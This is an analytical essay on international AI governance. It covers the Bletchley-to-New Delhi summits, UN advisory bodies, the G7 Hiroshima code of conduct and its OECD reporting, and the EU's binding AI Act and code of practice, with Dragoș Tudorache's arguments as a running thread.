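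The hosts seem to have understood this, because they kept China out of some of the discussions. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" sessions with like-minded countries, Fortune (2023) reported. China signed the Declaration on the first day, and its vice-minister Wu Zhaohui offered to help build an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). China did not join the testing agreement on the second day. The countries that did were nearly the group Tudorache had in mind in 2022. The United States, Japan, Australia and South Korea took part, but India, also on his list, did not.

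Inviting China had some benefits even on these terms. Fortune noted that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than the Declaration's. Opinion on the danger therefore did not divide neatly between democracies and other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, considered the relationships and trust officials built around the summit about as important as the commitments.

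One argument for governing AI through the United Nations is that many countries were not at Bletchley. Only three African states, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed the Declaration. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed an advisory body of experts on AI. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. People in those countries will use AI and suffer from its failures whether or not their governments help to write the rules. The experts recommended an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel's 40 members assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities, and every state can discuss policy at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

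Neither body has much power. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, describes their mandate as primarily consultative in *Global governance of AI* and notes that they cannot set binding rules for governments or companies. The mandate is weak partly because membership is universal, so governments that use AI to watch their citizens also have a say in it. According to the Council of the EU, António Costa, who chairs the EU's national leaders as president of the European Council, nevertheless asked the UN Security Council in September 2025 for international regulation as ambitious as the AI Act. There is no record of a similar appeal by Tudorache.

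By May 2024 Tudorache had changed his mind about China, or at least had found a subject that Europe had to discuss with it. He said on the One Decision podcast that the AI Act was not equipped to deal with AI that might escape human control, and that talks about this possibility would have to include China because the issue concerned "the whole of mankind". He mentioned the G7, which does not include China, and the coming summits in Seoul and Paris as places to begin.

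The two positions can be reconciled. Countries that want to accept one another's tests of hiring software need similar ideas about discrimination, so it makes sense for democracies to work on such tests together. But a limit on the most dangerous systems would fail if any country able to build them ignored it, whatever its form of government. Dearlove's comparison supports this, since the disarmament talks would have been useless without the Soviet Union. A gathering like Bletchley may be a better place than the UN to negotiate such a limit, because few states can train frontier models. Tudorache never set out this division of labour, and he did not explain how democracies that had written the rules among themselves would persuade China to accept a limit.

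### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Tudorache hoped that leaders would use the meetings after Bletchley to decide where to draw the line, and they began to do so in Seoul in May 2024. Britain and South Korea organised the discussions around the safety of the most advanced models, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*, and its *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) list of participants again included China. The EU and ten countries agreed to launch a network of AI safety institutes, according to the Council of the EU. Major developers also promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. These thresholds resemble Tudorache's "point", but he wanted humanity to choose it collectively, and the Seoul commitments left the choice to each company.

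He expected the Seoul summit to prepare for the one in Paris, but the French government named the February 2025 gathering the AI Action Summit and extended the agenda to culture, jobs and economic growth. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) describes the change in its title. US Vice President JD Vance opened by saying, "I’m not here this morning to talk about AI safety", as quoted in GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025).

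Europe's leaders had also changed their emphasis. At Bletchley, von der Leyen had called for "AI safety standards that are accepted worldwide", Agence Europe reported. In Paris she promised to "cut red tape", and President Macron wanted lighter regulation, according to Tech Brew (2025). Some 60 participants signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused, according to Torchio's *The Paris Summit* (2025). The two countries best placed to lead a club of democracies on frontier AI had thus rejected a statement that China signed, though it was mostly about development goals and would not have restrained anyone's models.

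India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its seven themes included "safe and trusted AI", skills, science and economic development. The last three are more pressing for many of the countries that were missing from Bletchley, and a summit that ignored these topics would have had trouble attracting their governments. But the wider agenda left less time for the subject of the MEPs' letter. According to *AI Safety Summit 2023*, Switzerland is due to host the following summit in Geneva in 2027.

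The MEPs had asked for principles on the development, control and deployment of very powerful AI that legislators could turn into law. The summits produced voluntary testing before release for deployment, and thresholds set by the companies themselves for development and control. No summit agreement obliges a government to change its laws. The scientific work begun at Bletchley has lasted better. The British government had asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the safety of advanced AI. He published the first full edition shortly before the Paris summit and the second shortly before the one in New Delhi.

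## Voluntary codes and binding law: the G7 Hiroshima process

The safety promises that companies made at the Seoul summit were voluntary, and Tudorache had argued in September 2023 that such promises were not enough. He told Axios that the EU's code on misinformation had shown that "solely with voluntary compliance you're not achieving anything".

He applied the lesson to the commitments the White House had announced that July. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised to test their models before release, let outsiders test them too, guard them against theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Tudorache called this a good start but objected that governments were still relying on companies' self-discipline and "their own moral compass". In June he had told MEPs that "hoping that companies will self-regulate is not enough", according to the European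 Parliament's *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga (díospóireacht)* (2023), the Irish-language page for the debate on the AI Act. The companies themselves wrote that they intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

### What happened to the disinformation code

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla were the first to sign the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, in 2018. They promised, among other things, to close fake accounts and label political advertising. When the Commission reviewed the code in 2020, it found that the platforms had become more open about their policies, but that they applied the code unevenly and nobody had agreed on how to measure success. A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories. Twitter left in May 2023, and the Commission had no power under the code to stop it.

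By then the EU had passed the Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, a few weeks before Tudorache's interview. Those platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including those to elections, and the Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X, as Twitter is now called, €120 million for breaking the law's transparency rules.

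This history mostly supports Tudorache, although his account was imprecise. He said the EU had needed six or seven years to learn its lesson, but the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act only two years after the platforms signed the disinformation code. His figure fits better if he was also thinking of a 2016 code on hate speech. The Commission's review also does not support his phrase "not achieving anything". The EU kept the code, which has been part of the system set up by the Digital Services Act since July 2025. Regulators use it as a benchmark to judge whether a platform has done enough about disinformation. The EU therefore concluded that a voluntary code needs a law behind it, which is a narrower lesson than the one Tudorache drew.

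### From Hiroshima to a code of conduct

G7 leaders, joined by the EU, met in Hiroshima in May 2023 and started a joint process on generative AI. On 31 May Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's head of digital policy, proposed a voluntary code at a meeting of the Trade and Technology Council in Sweden. She said the AI Act would take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which was "obviously way too late" (Blenkinsop, 2023, *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks*). She wanted a draft within weeks and said it might include watermarks and external audits. According to the law firm Covington, the EU and the US would then submit the code to the G7 as a joint proposal.

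On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, G7 leaders agreed on the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which sets out eleven actions for developers. Several of these concern safety. Developers should look for risks and reduce them before and after release, watch for misuse of released models, and protect models against hackers and dishonest employees. Other actions concern openness. Developers should publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model, share information about incidents with governments and one another, disclose how they manage risk, and help people recognise AI-generated content. They should also invest in safety research, support international technical standards, and protect personal data and copyright. Finally, they should give priority to AI that helps with problems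 such as climate change and disease, a worthy aim that places no restrictions on them.

Vestager's watermarks are in the final text. Her external audits became "independent external testing measures", which developers should use alongside their own.

Tudorache seems not to have commented publicly on the G7 code, and his verdict on the White House commitments should not be taken as his view of it. His remarks to Fleming-Jones about a week before the G7 agreement concerned only the negotiations in Brussels. Benifei, however, supported the planned code in the June debate, on condition that nobody tried to use it in place of binding rules.

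The G7 governments described the code similarly, asking companies to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The European Commission said the code would complement the AI Act, and Ursula von der Leyen urged developers to sign it as soon as possible (*Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles*, 2023).

### The attempt to replace the law with a code

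Less than three weeks later, three of those governments, Italy, France and Germany, proposed what Benifei had warned against. Their paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and recommended "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow the Hiroshima principles. Developers would have to publish a model card, a document describing how a model works, what it can do and where it fails. They would face no sanctions at first, but the EU could create some later if companies repeatedly broke the code's transparency requirements and did not correct the problem.

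The three governments argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications, not in the technology, so the law should regulate applications. That is reasonable for software that ranks job applicants, but it works less well for a model that can help people write malicious code, because the danger exists in every product built on the model and the model's developer is best placed to find it.

The Parliament insisted on putting rules in the law itself, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Silicon UK's *Sam Altman Ouster Adds Fuel To EU AI Regulation Debate* reports that Parliament's negotiators had already walked out of a meeting over the issue, and that one of them, unnamed, called the paper "a declaration of war". OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning. Benifei took the dismissal as proof that "we cannot rely on voluntary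 agreements brokered by visionary leaders".

The Parliament largely won. The agreement of December 2023 sets binding duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable, a two-tier system that the three governments had expressly opposed. The governments did get a role for codes, since the Act lets developers use a code of practice to show that they comply.

### The case for a voluntary code

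The G7 governments agreed on their code five months after the Hiroshima summit, whereas the EU took more than five years to get from the first draft of the AI Act to enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. The code also applies well beyond Europe. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, the American company Inflection AI supported it because it would extend the White House commitments to the rest of the world. In May 2024, Japan started a group of countries that support the process. The group began with 49 members and had grown to 66 countries and regions by March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the Washington advocacy group CAIDP.

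Countries with different laws could also agree to the code. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, compared the rules of the G7 members and found them highly compatible with it. They point out that most companies developing advanced AI are based in G7 countries, so common rules there would spare these companies from repeating the same compliance work. The code comes close to the model of cooperation Tudorache described in Washington in 2022. The G7 text states that different jurisdictions may carry out the actions in their own ways.

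The process also continued after the change of government in Washington. The Trade and Technology Council has not met since Donald Trump returned to office, but G7 leaders, including Trump's administration, said in June 2025 that they would build on the Hiroshima process. This is probably partly because the code places no obligations on the United States.

### What the companies reported

Nobody can punish a company for ignoring a voluntary code, the code's duties may be too vague to check, and the companies most likely to take part are those with the least to hide. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a 2024 paper that the Japanese government helped to fund, supports the code but describes its eleven actions as too vague for developers to carry out without more detail.

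The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code. In February 2025 the OECD opened a website where organisations can answer 39 questions about how they manage risk, and 19 organisations filed reports in time for the first round that April. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, a large group of Japanese companies including NTT and SoftBank, and some less expected participants, such as Fayston Preparatory School. Meta, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were not on the list, although all three had sat on the task force that helped to design the questions, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

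Few others followed, bringing the total to 24 in November 2025 and 25 by May 2026. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, calculated that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force had filed. They also explain that participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or its AI partnership, or that has accepted the OECD's principles on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so the Chinese makers of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot take part.

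A customer can learn from the reports how a supplier looks for risks and who is responsible for them. The OECD (2025) concluded from the first round that many developers were using increasingly sophisticated methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Some organisations told Bogen and colleagues or earlier researchers that reporting had helped them find gaps and agree internally on who does what.

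The reports are much less useful for checking whether a company keeps its promises. Bogen and colleagues read all 24 and found that most were general and hard to verify. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. This was partly because many of the questions only asked whether an organisation did something. The reports are also hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages, and thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Some of the large developers, which had the most staff and faced the most scrutiny, gave less detail than smaller companies and referred readers to documents they had already published.

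Making the reports easier to compare might reduce participation. When researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested ranking or scoring the reports, organisations that had filed them objected. A company that expects a poor score can stop reporting. The OECD does not certify that the listed organisations comply with the code and leaves them responsible for the accuracy of their answers.

The timing also weakens the argument that a voluntary code is faster. Vestager wanted a code to cover the years before the AI Act applied. The first reports came out eighteen months after the G7 agreement, about three months before the Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to apply.

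In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler questionnaire, with separate questions for companies that develop models and those that use them. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, according to the OECD (2026). Anthropic and Google, which had filed in the first round, were not on the list, and neither was Meta. Many of the other participants were small French firms, recruited while France held the G7 presidency. This wider participation will teach the OECD more about ordinary users of AI than about the few companies whose models could do the most damage.

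### The EU's code of practice

The EU published its own code for general-purpose models in July 2025. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still comply with the AI Act and show their compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, though Google complained that the code could slow down AI in Europe. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code would "throttle" the development of frontier models.

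Some MEPs told CSIS, which does not name them, that the G7's code was the best starting point for the European one. They said that once the G7 had made it detailed enough, companies following it should be presumed to meet the EU's requirements. The EU instead had independent experts write a separate and much more detailed code, with contributions from more than a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners.

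The rules on testing for dangerous capabilities show how much the results differ, for example when a developer about to release a frontier model suspects that it could help criminals break into computer networks.

Under the G7 code, developers should test their models in a secure environment at several stages, especially before release. They should pay attention, "as appropriate", to "offensive cyber capabilities", chemical and biological weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself. This list closely follows the White House commitments. The G7 did not define a test result that should stop a release. If a developer skips the tests, no regulator can act on the basis of the code, and the developer can leave the matter out of its OECD report or decline to file one.

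A developer that signs the safety chapter of the EU code must decide in advance how much risk it will accept. It then evaluates the model for risks of cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, normally with help from independent evaluators. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must explain why in a report to the Commission's AI Office. If it skips the tests, it breaks both its promise and the AI Act, which requires the evaluation. The AI Office can then test the model, restrict its sale and fine the company. A developer that never signed has the same duty to evaluate and faces the same penalties.

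The EU code does leave one important decision to each developer, which sets its own level of acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge that level, but its staff would have to argue with people who know the model far better than they do. Benifei and the Irish liberal Michael McNamara, who lead the Parliament's working group on AI, called the code a compromise and a first layer of protection, and worried about how it would work in practice, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

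The European code supports Tudorache on the main question. Meta faced no consequences for staying out of the first OECD reports, but when it refused to sign the code in Brussels, it still had to obey the law and only gave up the easiest way to prove that it does. Chatham House thinks many companies signed to avoid the risk of breaking the Act or damaging their reputations. According to Hersey's *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'* (2025), the law even affects the voluntary reports, in which companies cite EU legislation as an influence on how they manage AI.

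Supporters of voluntary codes are still partly right. If legislators had written detailed testing methods into the AI Act in 2023, many would have gone out of date, and experts can revise a code faster than the Parliament can amend a law. The G7 code also remains useful in countries without such a law, where a company's own report may be the only information a customer can get.
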